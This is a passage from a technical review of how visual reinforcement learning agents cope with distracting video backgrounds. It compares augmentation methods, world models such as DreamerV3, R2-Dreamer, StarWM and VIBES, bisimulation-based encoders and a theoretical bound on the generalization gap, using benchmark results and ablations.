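Here π is the actor, and the formula omits SAC's bonus for randomness. The actor must choose an action that suits the real situation even when its own view is rotated. The critic trains as in SVEA, with altered current images and unaltered targets.

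SVEA still scored lower than the other methods when agents were trained only with geometric augmentations, so overlay and convolution were not what limited it. Under large rotations, SVEA averaged 254, compared with 507 for DrQ with augmentation of all inputs and 760 for SADA. Almuzairee and colleagues trained agents with shifts alone on robot manipulation tasks from another benchmark, Meta-World, and tested them with large shifts. SVEA succeeded in 30 percent of attempts on average and SADA in 68 percent. Both comparisons suggest that the main difference is how the actor is trained.

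SADA's training images, however, include shifts and rotations of up to 180 degrees, so its score of 690 is not evidence that an agent can handle an unfamiliar kind of movement. When Almuzairee and colleagues trained agents on one group of augmentations, they scored them on the matching group of tests. Training an agent only with overlay and convolution, then testing it under rotation, would show more directly whether robustness to one group carries over to the other.

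Adding more kinds of augmentation made SADA less robust to the original ones, at least after the same million training steps. It averaged 846 on color_hard and 512 on video_hard when it trained only with color and photograph changes, but 762 and 441 when it also trained with rotations and shifts.

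## Tests of world models on moving backgrounds

Augmentation prepares an agent for new backgrounds by altering its training images. A world model raises the different problem of what to predict, because a model that learns to predict the whole image must also predict the video behind the robot. In this section's experiments, the distractors are present during training.

### Why reconstruction is vulnerable

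Dreamer's reconstruction loss compares the redrawn image ô with the real image o. In its simplest form, it adds up the squared error at every pixel i:

L = Σ (ôᵢ − oᵢ)²

The reconstruction loss weights a pixel on the robot the same as a pixel on a passing car. Suppose a thin arm covers 3 percent of the image and the average error per pixel is the same everywhere. Reconstructing the arm perfectly would lower the loss by 3 percent, about as much as cutting the background error by 3.1 percent. The features can hold only limited information, so training tends to fill them with details of the background.

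A still background causes less trouble than a moving one because the decoder, the network that redraws the image, can store the background in its weights. The features then only have to describe what changes, which is mostly the robot. When a video plays in the background, most of the image changes. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) argue in *R2-Dreamer* that a model can then reproduce the background in detail while missing small objects that are critical to the task.

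Dreamer also assumes that the model's current state contains everything from the past that helps explain the current image. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* points out that training therefore favors states that retain information about earlier video frames. The actor then trains on imagined sequences that include the background.

Srivastava and colleagues used the dynamic medium level of the Distracting Control Suite to test the effect of pixel reconstruction. A recurrent SAC agent that learned to predict its own next state averaged 244 after 500,000 steps. Adding pixel reconstruction lowered the average to 147. CoRe, which predicts the features of the next image, averaged 480.

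A contrastive loss alone was not enough. CURL averaged 223 on this level, and a recurrent version averaged 232. CoRe's advantage came from combining the contrastive loss with a model of how the state changes.

### Matching features instead of pixels

R2-Dreamer keeps most of DreamerV3 but removes the decoder. An encoder turns the image into a vector e, and a small network turns the world model's state into a vector k of the same length. Training then looks at the correlations between the two vectors over a batch of experience. With Cᵢⱼ as the correlation between feature i of k and feature j of e, the loss is:

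L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

The first term is lowest when each feature of k rises and falls with the matching feature of e. The second, weighted by α, discourages different features from carrying the same information. Without it, they could all become copies of one another.

This loss isn't summed over pixels, so large objects don't automatically outweigh small ones. It also doesn't need random shifts of the training images, which can push a small object out of view. On 20 tasks without distractors, R2-Dreamer scored about as well as DreamerV3 and trained 1.59 times faster. It had a clearer advantage on DMC-Subtle, a set of tasks in which Morihira and colleagues shrank important objects. In their version of reacher, the target is a third of its usual size.

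Nothing in the loss identifies the robot, however. If the image features describe the video, the world model's state has to describe it too.

### The same clips in order and shuffled

A video background adds clutter to the picture and motion that a model can learn to predict. *StarWM* (2026) separates the two using the video_hard clips. In one condition, each clip plays in order, one frame per simulator step. In the other, each step shows a random frame from the same clip, which keeps the clutter but removes the smooth motion.

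The experiment uses video_hard's visuals but not its zero-shot protocol. The agents train with the video present and are scored on the same 100 clips they trained on, so their scores are not comparable with the video_hard averages for SVEA or ACO-MoE.

StarWM, the agent that the paper introduces, still uses reconstruction but restricts what reaches the world model:

1. The encoder divides the image into a grid of 8 by 8 positions.
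2. Four attention maps select positions in the grid, and only the features found there enter the world model.
3. A separate network handles the rest of the picture. The decoder uses its output to complete the image, but the agent discards it when it practices in imagination.

Two signals train the attention. The first is inverse dynamics, predicting the agent's action from two successive images, which directs attention to whatever the action moved. The second is a contrastive signal that favors content that stays similar from one frame to the next. Errors in the reconstructed image do not train the attention. A variant, StarWM-R, adds a third signal by predicting the reward from the selected features.

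These are the returns, averaged over three seeds:

| Agent | Clips | Walker walk | Walker run | Cheetah run | Cartpole swingup | Finger spin | Ball in cup catch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | In order | 327 | 95 | 73 | 160 | 218 | 118 | 165 |
| | Shuffled | 517 | 191 | 213 | 144 | 391 | 23 | 247 |
| R2-Dreamer | In order | 936 | 472 | 427 | 652 | 600 | 359 | 574 |
| | Shuffled | 158 | 57 | 150 | 140 | 98 | 239 | 140 |
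| StarWM | In order | 905 | 379 | 453 | 309 | 465 | 114 | 437 |
| | Shuffled | 851 | 435 | 469 | 563 | 414 | 98 | 472 |
| StarWM-R | In order | 857 | 503 | 405 | 771 | 391 | 304 | 538 |
| | Shuffled | 873 | 536 | 432 | 651 | 460 | 303 | 542 |

DreamerV3 averaged 826 on these tasks without video, so it lost about four-fifths of its return when the clips played in order. R2-Dreamer had the highest average with ordered clips but the lowest in the table with shuffled clips, so a test with only ordered clips would have made it look like the most robust of the four agents.

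Training lasted 3 million steps on ordered clips and 1 million on shuffled ones, so shorter training could explain part of R2-Dreamer's drop. But StarWM-R averaged 542 on the shuffled clips with the same 1 million steps, so the budget did not prevent learning. DreamerV3 scored higher on the shuffled clips despite a third of the training, which suggests that smooth motion hurt it more than clutter did.

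A likely reason is that DreamerV3's training penalizes information in each new state that the model failed to predict. Smooth video is predictable, so keeping it in the state adds little to the penalty. Keeping a random frame adds much more, so the model may do better by leaving some of it out. For R2-Dreamer, *StarWM* suggests that the loss provides too little signal to learn from when backgrounds are random. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

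One experiment gives better evidence about why StarWM works. Its designers let errors from the decoder and the world model adjust the attention as well, and the return on walker walk with shuffled clips fell from 873 to 181. On cheetah run, the attention spread almost evenly over the picture, with an entropy of 4.15 out of a possible 4.16. The attention remained more concentrated when only the world model's errors trained it. This suggests that reconstruction causes the spreading, as the pixel-counting argument predicts.

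StarWM doesn't need the robot to stand out by color. It still scored about 890 on walker walk in both conditions when the walker's colors were faded to match the background. Size mattered more than color, and when the walker took up only a quarter of its usual area, StarWM's return with shuffled clips fell from about 850 to 350. Without video, the small robots were as easy to control as the normal ones.

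### What the features keep

*StarWM* includes a simple environment called NoisyShape because a low return doesn't show which information the model lost. NoisyShape has no task to solve, and its rewards are random noise. A geometric shape appears at a random position in front of a random DAVIS frame. Two of the four actions change its color, and the other two change its size and, eventually, its shape.

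After training each world model, the experimenters froze it and trained small networks, called probes, to identify the shape's properties from the model's features. They did this with features computed from an image and with features the model predicted 15 steps ahead without any more images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Shape, from image | Shape, after 15 steps | Size, from image | Size, after 15 steps | Color, from image | Color, after 15 steps |
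|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 69 | 29 | 99 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| R2-Dreamer | 38 | 25 | 75 | 33 | 99 | 71 |
| StarWM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance | 25 | 25 | 33 | 33 | 25 | 25 |

DreamerV3 kept the object's color but lost nearly all information about its shape during imagination. It also kept the object's position, even though this changed at random and was useless for prediction. In a version with 20 possible background frames, a probe identified the frame 82 percent of the time from DreamerV3's features, but only 5 percent of the time, or chance level, from StarWM's.

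When the object moved in a straight line and bounced off the edges, StarWM's features contained an accurate position for it, so the model doesn't discard all positions.

Large backgrounds explain only part of DreamerV3's failure, because unpredictable movement by the object also lowered the probes' accuracy. The probes were right every time when the background was plain and the object's position was fixed. When the position was random and the background was still plain, accuracy for shape after 15 steps fell to 68 percent. Adding random video frames lowered it to 29 percent.

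NoisyShape suits StarWM particularly well because the relevant properties are exactly the ones the actions control. Many real tasks also depend on things the agent can't control directly.

### Contrastive learning and smooth video

*Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) replaced Dreamer's reconstruction with a matching problem. Given its current state and a sequence of actions, the model has to distinguish features of the resulting image from features of other images. It does this for individual patches of the image.

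Li trained agents for 1 million steps on finger spin, cheetah run and walker walk, with three seeds. Without distractors, the contrastive agent eventually performed about as well as Dreamer. With full-color Kinetics video in the background, it did substantially better on all three tasks, while Dreamer made little progress. Li presents the results as learning curves and compares against the original Dreamer, not DreamerV3.

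A third agent predicted the features of future images but was not trained to distinguish those features from those of other images. It was competitive in the plain scene but stayed near its starting performance on all three tasks when colored balls moved in the background. Li suggests the agent could achieve a low loss by encoding the motion of the balls.

A contrastive loss can also encourage features that describe the background. In StarWM, the loss makes the features of consecutive frames similar and pushes them away from those of a random frame in the training batch, which usually comes from another episode. It therefore favors anything that stays consistent within an episode and differs between episodes, which can include both the robot and a smoothly playing background video of a particular house.

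Removing the contrastive signal lowered returns substantially with shuffled clips. With ordered clips, it raised them slightly, because inverse dynamics could then direct the attention without a competing signal. On cartpole swingup with ordered clips, the full StarWM's attention had been mostly on the ends of the track instead of the cart.

*StarWM* describes the robot as the only consistent content when the frames are shuffled, but this is slightly exaggerated because all the frames in an episode still come from one clip and can share rooms and colors. Shuffling frames across clips would be a cleaner test. Li's agent might have the same weakness as StarWM or R2-Dreamer, but Li tested it only on continuous motion, not on shuffled frames.

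### The reacher target and the ball in the cup

In reacher, the agent cannot move the target, and in ball in cup catch, it moves the ball only indirectly, through the string attached to the cup. The reward depends on the target and the ball, but neither helps much in predicting the agent's latest action, so inverse dynamics does little to train StarWM to represent them.

The target stays still during an episode and moves between episodes, so the contrastive signal can preserve it if no video offers an easier match. These are the returns on reacher:

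| Clips | StarWM | StarWM-R | DreamerV3 | R2-Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 391 | 789 | 881 | 947 |
| Shuffled | 690 | 657 | 450 | 66 |

StarWM did well without reward guidance when the frames were shuffled, but reward guidance doubled its return with ordered video. A version of NoisyShape with a second, motionless object shows the same pattern. Probes predicting this object's position from StarWM's features explained about 80 percent of the variation when the background frames were random, but at most 13 percent with ordered video.

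DreamerV3's score of 881 on reacher is surprisingly high, given its average of 165 on the other six tasks with ordered clips. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct the whole image, so its training doesn't specifically remove the target, which may have helped here. The background also differed from the other tasks because reacher's camera looks down and can't see the usual backdrop, so the experimenters pasted DAVIS frames behind the arm and target. For the shuffled condition, they drew each frame from a random clip, which mixed the frames more thoroughly than in the other tasks.

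The ball is a harder problem because it also moves within an episode. StarWM scored 114 with ordered clips and 98 with shuffled ones, compared with 948 without video. Reward guidance raised both scores to about 300. *StarWM* describes this as a recovery, but it is still about two-thirds below the score without video.

Srivastava and colleagues had found that contrastive learning can also remove the reacher target. They tried a version of CoRe that compared each image only with others from the same episode. This lowered the return on reacher but not on the other tasks. All images from one episode show the target in the same place, so its position doesn't help tell them apart. StarWM's comparison frames mostly come from other episodes, where the target is somewhere else. Whether a contrastive loss keeps a motionless object therefore depends largely on which images it compares.

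Without a reward, a model can't learn whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters to the task. A moving landmark could be the goal in one task and background in another, even if the images are identical.

### VIBES and current scores on the Distracting Control Suite

VIBES, the agent in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (November 2026), uses the reward from the start. Its aim is a state that treats two histories as the same if they lead to the same rewards and to equivalent futures, whatever the agent does next. Such a grouping is called a bisimulation. With s as the model's state, a as the action and r as the reward, training maximizes the sum over time of:

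log p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log q(sₜ | full history) + log p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

The last term rewards a state that predicts the reward. The first two compare two predictions of the next state. The world model, p, predicts from the previous state and action, while a second network, the adversary q, also receives all the earlier images. If the encoder discards information needed for the prediction, the adversary does better and the objective falls, so training pushes the encoder to keep that information. The pressure to discard the background comes from the narrow state, a vector of 50 numbers with a fixed length and a fixed amount of added noise, since the formula itself doesn't penalize keeping the background.

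The test used the dynamic easy level and 500,000 training steps. The table separates reacher from the other five tasks.

| Agent | Mean of six tasks | Reacher easy | Mean of other five | Videos used for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 655 | Held out |
| HRSSM | 599 | 598 | 599 | Held out |
| CoRe | 586 | 340 | 635 | Held out |
| CURL | 391 | 253 | 419 | Held out |
| QT-Opt with RAD | 343 | 428 | 326 | Apparently the training videos |
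| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 | 266 | Held out |
| DBC | 68 | 89 | 64 | Held out |

VIBES's lead over CoRe, an agent from 2021, comes almost entirely from the reacher task. On the other five tasks, the two are only 20 points apart, and CoRe is significantly better on walker walk (744 to 574). HRSSM, which adds image masking and a bisimulation loss to a Dreamer model, scores significantly lower than VIBES on average, but reacher is the only individual task where the difference is significant.

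The reacher result makes sense because the reward depends on the target's position and VIBES has to predict the reward. However, the state can omit anything that doesn't affect the current task's reward, so the agent may have to learn a new one when the task changes.

Two ablations show what each part of the objective contributes:

| Version | Mean | Reacher easy |
|---|---|---|
| Full VIBES | 701 | 930 |
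| Without the adversary | 606 | 925 |
| With reconstruction in place of the adversary | 417 | 360 |

The adversary adds 95 points on average but almost nothing on reacher. The paper suggests that the adversary helps most when the image doesn't fully reveal the robot's state, for example because the background or camera is moving too.

Because the encoder's noise is fixed, the objectives of the two ablations differ only in the reconstruction term, apart from any difference in weighting. Adding that term lowered the mean from 606 to 417. Srivastava and colleagues had seen the same effect five years earlier with a different agent. On walker walk, however, the version with reconstruction scored 639, compared with 556 for the version without the adversary.

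Reconstruction also doesn't explain all of DreamerV3's low score. The reconstruction version of VIBES beat DreamerV3 by 140 points, so other design differences must account for that gap. DreamerV3 doesn't fail with every realistic background. It matches VIBES on Realistic ManiSkill, a set of robot-arm tasks in which the background stays still during an episode.

### Are the rows comparable?

The paper says it scored every method on held-out videos, but it copied several rows from earlier work. The CoRe and CURL scores come from Srivastava and colleagues, who also used held-out videos. VIBES used the same split, so these rows match the new runs in this respect.

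The QT-Opt score, the best of Stone and colleagues' 2021 results at this level, appears to come from tests on the training videos. If so, QT-Opt had an easier test than VIBES, and VIBES's 358-point lead may understate its advantage. The same applies to the SAC with RAD and QT-Opt with DrQ scores that the paper copied.

Training time matters more in the comparison with CoRe, which reached 722 after 1 million steps. VIBES reached a similar average with about half as much experience, but the table doesn't show whether it would stay ahead with longer training.

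DBC's score of 68 shows how much the choice of test can matter. DBC also trains its encoder to group situations with similar rewards and futures, but does so by estimating distances between them. The table below gives its averages on the five tasks that all three tests share, which exclude ball in cup catch.

| Test | DBC's mean return |
|---|---|
| Kinetics driving videos, background only | 472 |
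| Two DAVIS training videos, background only | 193 |
| Dynamic easy level, with camera and color changes | 62 |

The first drop could reflect the switch from gray to color video, although the clips also differ in content. The second drop comes after camera and color changes are added, but the number of videos also increases from two to four. Someone could cite a real result to support either the claim that DBC is robust to video backgrounds or the claim that it fails on them.

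## Large comparisons and theory of the performance drop

Methods for coping with distractors usually differ in several ways, so one can rarely tell from a high return which part of a method dealt with the background. Two groups have compared many methods in a common setup, changing one part at a time. A third has derived an upper bound on the return an agent can lose when a distractor appears.

### A baseline that predicts rewards and transitions

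Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, tested how well an agent could do without distances, augmentation, contrastive losses or a full world model. Their baseline is SAC with two extra losses:

L = (h′ − P(h, a))² + (r − R(P(h, a)))²

Here h and h′ are the encoder's features for the current and next image. P predicts the next features from the action a, and R predicts the reward r from those predicted features. The agents trained on six control-suite tasks, with Kinetics driving clips playing in the background during both training and scoring.

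Performance collapsed without reward prediction, since the encoder can then bring the first loss to zero by giving every image the same features. Removing transition prediction caused only a slight drop on most tasks. A linear reward predictor did worse than a small network. Tomar and colleagues suggest that the linear predictor pushes the encoder to keep only what determines the reward, such as the robot's speed, although choosing an action also requires the joint positions.

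On average, the baseline scored higher than DBC, Dreamer and TIA, a version of Dreamer that models the background separately. Adding image reconstruction to the baseline lowered its scores, and so did replacing transition prediction with a contrastive loss. Tomar and colleagues copied the DBC and TIA scores from the papers that introduced those methods, so not all the methods were run in the same test.

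The contrastive result seems to conflict with that of CoRe, which did well by combining a contrastive loss with a recurrent model. Tomar and colleagues also tried a recurrent model, and predicting further ahead lowered performance on all six tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that CoRe's tests included a moving camera, which may make memory of earlier frames more useful.

Random crops did help. Tomar and colleagues attribute this to the robot's central position, which means that a crop cuts away background and never the robot. They checked by moving the robot off-center or making it smaller on cheetah run and walker walk. These are the normalized scores:

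| Augmentation | Standard view | Off-center | Zoomed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 0.34 ± 0.14 | 0.30 ± 0.08 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| Flip | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.23 ± 0.07 |

They call the performance drop with cropping drastic, but the margins of error overlap. An 84-by-84 crop keeps 71 percent of a 100-by-100 image, so most of the video remains. The benefit of cropping may come mainly from shifting the image, as in Laskin and colleagues' tests without distractors.

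The ranking of methods changed with the type of augmentation, the presence of distractors and how often the agent received a reward. On Atari games, which had no distractors, the two prediction losses improved the underlying agent only slightly. In the ball in cup catch task, an untrained agent may go a long time without reward, so reward prediction provides little training signal. Reconstructing only the robot, on a black background, worked well on this task, but it requires knowing which pixels belong to the robot. All the video tests used the same kind of clip, so they can't show whether the ranking also depends on the type of distractor.

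### Five distance-based methods in one setup

Luo and colleagues varied the type of distractor. They tested five methods that train the encoder to make distances between feature vectors match differences in behavior: DBC, a normalized version called DBC-normed, MICo, RAP and SimSR. In simplified form, the target distance between two images is:

d(x₁, x₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ d(x₁′, x₂′)

The first part compares the immediate rewards and the second compares what happens next. Two images of the same pose in front of different videos should lead to the same rewards, so their distance should be zero and the encoder should give them the same features.

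The comparison also included plain SAC and DeepMDP, which predicts rewards and its own next features, much like Tomar and colleagues' baseline. Luo and colleagues count 370 combinations of task and distractor:

| Input | Distractor | Tasks | Settings | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint positions and velocities | Extra random numbers | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Joint positions and velocities | Random numbers mixed into the state | 6 | 5 | 30 |
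| Images, same backgrounds in training and scoring | None, gray or color photograph, gray or color video, random pixels | 14 | 6 | 84 |
| Images, new backgrounds in scoring | Gray or color photograph, gray or color video | 14 | 4 | 56 |

The first row counts 20 combinations twice, because its two series of noise settings share one setting. Each combination had 12 seeds for state inputs and 5 for images. Training lasted about 2 million steps, four times as long as in most of the tests described so far.

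Gray video, the usual test in papers on distance-based methods, was not much harder than the plain background for SAC and DeepMDP. SAC's performance dropped little even on unseen gray videos. New backgrounds were harder for all the methods when the videos were in color.

Random pixels were the hardest background, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues had found on Atari. Luo and colleagues suggest that the difference between Atari and the control suite may explain the discrepancy. Repetition could also matter, because each video setting repeats about 1,000 frames, while the random pixels are new at every step.

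All the methods struggled when they were trained with one photograph as the background and tested with a new one. Because the photograph stays the same throughout training, this test is much closer to a zero-shot test than to Stone and colleagues' static setting.

The image results also help with the question of the missing floor. In walker walk, the altered backgrounds replace 92.6 percent of the pixels, leaving little besides the robot. The best method on this task still averaged 909 over the six backgrounds. Even if it scored a perfect 1,000 in the plain scene, it averaged at least 891 in the other five. Unlike Fang and colleagues' DreamerV3 agent, these agents have no memory beyond three frames, so three frames of the robot are evidently enough for walking if the agent trains that way.

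The state-based tests separate lost information from difficulty in learning. When Luo and colleagues appended random numbers to the robot's state, returns fell moderately. A network can ignore these extra inputs. In a harder version, they multiplied the combined vector of state and noise by a fixed random matrix, so every input contained some of both. All the agents then did much worse as the noise grew stronger, although the inverse matrix would have recovered the state exactly.

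### What explained the gains

SimSR had the highest scores on most state-based tasks, and RAP did best on most image-based ones. DBC came last overall and also scored low in the VIBES comparison. Further tests point to causes other than the choice of distance, although the rankings alone suggest that some distances work better than others.

Layer normalization rescales each feature vector to a standard mean and spread. Luo and colleagues added it to every method and tested them on six state-based tasks with 32 strong noise inputs. The table gives the mean return over the six tasks.

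| Method | Trains on distances | Without layer normalization | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | 776 | 772 |

SimSR did not improve because it already normalizes its features in another way. DeepMDP more than doubled its return and matched SimSR without using distances. SimSR also trains its encoder to predict its own next features, and its scores fell sharply without that loss. Normalization and feature prediction therefore seem to account for most of SimSR's success.

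In this setup, DBC is essentially DeepMDP with a distance loss added. With layer normalization, DBC scored 312 and DeepMDP scored 790, so the extra loss appears to have hurt performance.

RAP's lead on images is not good evidence that learning distances helps, either. Its published settings give almost no weight to the angle between feature vectors, and Luo and colleagues note that this nearly disables the distance learning. RAP also kept its own learning rates and used 100 features, while most of the other methods used 50.

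To measure filtering directly, Luo and colleagues defined a denoising factor:

D = (N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average distance between the features of two observations with the same robot state but different distractors. N is the average distance between the features of two observations drawn at random from the agent's experience. If P is 1 and N is 4, D is 0.6. A perfect encoder has P = 0 and D = 1.

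Each agent visits different states, so comparing their denoising factors directly would be unfair. Luo and colleagues therefore let a SAC agent collect the experience and trained a second encoder on it, which did not affect the agent's behavior. On the six state-based tasks, the distance losses filtered out some noise, but feature prediction alone did better. Adding a distance loss to feature prediction generally did not improve the results.

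There is also a theoretical reason to expect distractors to hurt methods based on bisimulation. The original bisimulation distance compares two situations under every possible action, and Luo and colleagues prove that distractors do not affect it at all. Practical methods compare situations only under the actions the current agent would take. Suppose an agent in the same pose chooses one action in front of a street and another in front of a forest. If the immediate rewards then differ, the distance is no longer zero, and training encourages the encoder to keep the two backgrounds apart. This can happen even when both actions are optimal. The guarantee holds for these methods only if the background already does not affect which actions the agent chooses.

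VIBES does not contradict these results, because its objective contains no distances between pairs of images.

### A bound on the lost return

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, studied the zero-shot case mathematically. Let G be the difference between the expected discounted return in the altered scene and the average discounted return over n training episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ:

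G ≤ λζ Σ γᵗ(νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1) + λε Σ γᵗνᵗ + L₁L₂ϱ(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + O(L₃K√(m/n)) + O(r_max √(log(1/δ)/n))

The sums run over the steps of an episode, from t = 0 to T, and γ is the discount. O(…) means "up to a constant factor". The five terms cover different sources of loss:

| Term | Source of loss | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different physics | ζ: largest difference between the next states in the two scenes |
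| 2 | Different starting positions | ε: largest difference between the starting states |
| 3 | The distractor | ϱ: largest shift in the features when the distractor appears; L₂: how fast the action can change with the features; L₁: how fast the reward can change with the action |
| 4 | Limited training experience | m: number of parameters in the policy; K: limit on their size; L₃: how fast the return can change with them |
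| 5 | Chance in the training episodes | r_max: largest possible reward per step |

The other two symbols are λ, which limits how fast the reward can change with the state, and ν, which limits how fast the next state can change with the current one. Both limits include the effect of the agent's action changing with the state.

The third term comes from the shift in features that a distractor causes. This shift is at most ϱ, which changes the action by at most L₂ϱ and the reward at that step by at most L₁L₂ϱ. Summing the discounted losses over a long episode multiplies this bound by about 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99.

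In the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, the physics and the distribution of starting positions stay the same, so the first two terms vanish. The last two would be present even without a distractor, so a new background affects the bound only through the feature shift. Lyu and colleagues call this shift the most critical factor because it is the only one a designer can control.

That is a weaker claim than saying the third term is the largest. If a policy has a million parameters and is trained on 500 episodes, √(m/n) is about 45 before multiplying by L₃ and K, so the fourth term could easily be larger. Designers can also influence L₂ by training a policy that responds less sharply to its features, as Lyu and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper.

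The proof leaves out an important part of the loss. It compares the rewards with and without the distractor at the same sequence of states, but a wrong action also changes the next state. If a walker puts its foot in the wrong place and falls, it loses reward for many steps afterwards. Under the paper's own assumptions, the two sequences can drift apart by up to

L₄L₂ϱ(νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1)

after t steps, where L₄ limits how fast the next state can change with the action. This extra loss also grows with ϱ, so including it would strengthen the case for stable features. It would also make the bound larger.

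The proof requires rewards and motion to change smoothly, but ball in cup catch has an all-or-nothing reward. The analysis also covers only agents that learn from their current behavior, while SAC and related algorithms learn from stored experience.

### Measuring the shift in features

Lyu and colleagues tested the idea with six methods: DrQ, CURL, PAD, SODA, SVEA and PIE-G. They trained each for 500,000 steps in the unaltered scene and recorded its movements. Then they altered the recorded images with color_hard, video_easy and video_hard and measured how much the features and actions changed. Because the robot's states stayed the same, any difference came from the altered images.

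SODA, SVEA and PIE-G mostly had smaller shifts than the other three methods on walker walk, finger spin and cartpole swingup. These are also the methods that score best in altered scenes. DrQ generally had the largest shifts in both features and actions.

Walker stand was an exception. Under color_hard and video_hard, DrQ's features changed less than those of SVEA and PIE-G, but its actions changed more. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to DrQ's larger L₂. On walker walk, they found that the ratio of squared action change to squared feature change in altered images reached 24 for DrQ and 7.8 for PIE-G.

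They conclude that the change in action is the better measure for comparing methods. Feature shifts also depend on the scale of the features. An encoder could double all its features while the next layer halved its weights, which would double ϱ without changing any action. The denoising factor avoids this because doubling the features doubles both P and N. But it doesn't show whether the actor is sensitive to the small differences that remain.

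The experiment supports a link between stable features and robustness, but it does not show that one causes the other, because the methods also differ in their training images and, for PIE-G, in the base agent. A cleaner test would vary only the strength of a single loss that stabilizes the features.

### Which pixels the agents use

Saliency maps estimate which pixels affect an agent's output. In *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) calculated how the critic's value would respond to small changes in each pixel. They kept the pixels with the strongest effect, either the top 5 or the top 2 percent depending on the task.

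In the SGQN paper's video_hard examples, the maps for earlier methods include patches of background, while the map for SGQN lies mostly on the robot. This fits the idea that the earlier agents still respond to the video, but the evidence is only example images, with no count over many frames. SGQN also trains on maps made by the same technique, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

The fixed percentage is also a problem when the task objects are small. Luo and colleagues report that they cover only about 1 percent of the image in ball in cup catch. A map that keeps the top 2 percent must therefore include at least as much background as task, even if the background barely affects the agent.

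SGQN's training provides stronger evidence. It adds two losses to SAC. A masking loss trains the critic to give the same value to the full image and to a copy that shows only the most influential pixels. A prediction loss trains the encoder to identify those pixels from an image blended with a photograph. Bertoin and colleagues tested the losses separately and together on the benchmark's five tasks:

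| Agent | Training scene | video_easy | video_hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with masking loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with prediction loss | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN (both losses) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

Adding the masking loss to the prediction loss doubled the score on video_hard. On walker walk, the video_hard score rose from 226 to 739. The score in the training scene didn't change, so better control of the robot can't explain the gain. A critic that depends on fewer pixels seems to lose less when the floor and background disappear.

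### Reruns, tuning and training time

Bertoin and colleagues reran the competing methods with the same network for all of them. SVEA averaged 468 on video_hard, the same as the average Hansen and colleagues had published. But its scores on individual tasks differed, with 498 instead of 403 on ball in cup catch and 747 instead of 834 on walker stand. A lead of 50 or 100 points on one task is therefore weak evidence that one method is better when the scores come from different papers.

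Even the action repeat can matter more than the choice of method. When Bertoin and colleagues changed it from 2 to 4 on finger spin, SGQN's video_hard score fell from 822 to 540.

Large comparisons remove many of these differences, but they may not tune every method equally well. Luo and colleagues mostly kept the published settings, which earlier researchers had chosen for plain and gray backgrounds. They also simplified some methods to isolate the effect of distances. They removed the inverse-dynamics loss and exploration bonus from DBC-normed, and ran MICo with a smaller network than in its original code. A low rank in their tables is therefore weaker evidence against the complete method than against its distance loss in that setup.

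Results for plain SAC differ between the two comparisons. In Tomar and colleagues' tests, it fell clearly behind the baseline, and they argue that the critic's early estimates are too noisy for the encoder to learn what to ignore. Luo and colleagues found SAC competitive with most specialized methods. Their agents trained about four times as long, so the specialized methods' extra losses may mainly speed up learning. Running both sets of agents on the same videos and comparing their full learning curves would test this.

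## Tests on fixed datasets of recorded behavior

An agent trained on a fixed dataset can learn to act on any link between background and action in the recordings, because it can't try the same action in front of another background. An agent that learns by trial and error can correct some of these mistakes. If it starts to treat a passing car in the background as a cue to jump, it loses reward and can learn to stop.

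The simplest way to learn from recordings is behavioral cloning, which trains the agent to reproduce the recorded action a from the image o by minimizing ‖π(φ(o)) − a‖², where φ is the encoder and π is the network that outputs actions. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards to train a critic, so the agent can in principle do better than the demonstrator.

### How a background becomes a cue

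In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) give an example with π0, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. They trained it further on one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and a second instruction filmed from another. When they gave it the second instruction from the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction, because it had learned to choose its action by the viewpoint.

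They also calculate how strong such a link can be. Suppose a dataset has two equal halves with no backgrounds and no task-relevant factors, such as object positions, in common. The normalized mutual information between background and position, which runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (each determines the other), is then:

I = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the variety within the halves, the sum of four entropies in bits. If each half has one background and one position, C is 0 and I is 1. More variety weakens the link but doesn't remove it. With eight equally likely backgrounds and eight equally likely positions in each half, C is 12 and I falls to 0.25.

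In the datasets built on the control suite, the demonstrators act on states instead of images, so the background cannot influence the recorded actions. Backgrounds and actions can still be correlated by chance. If a dataset contains 20 episodes, each with its own still background, a large network could use the background to identify the episode and memorize its actions.

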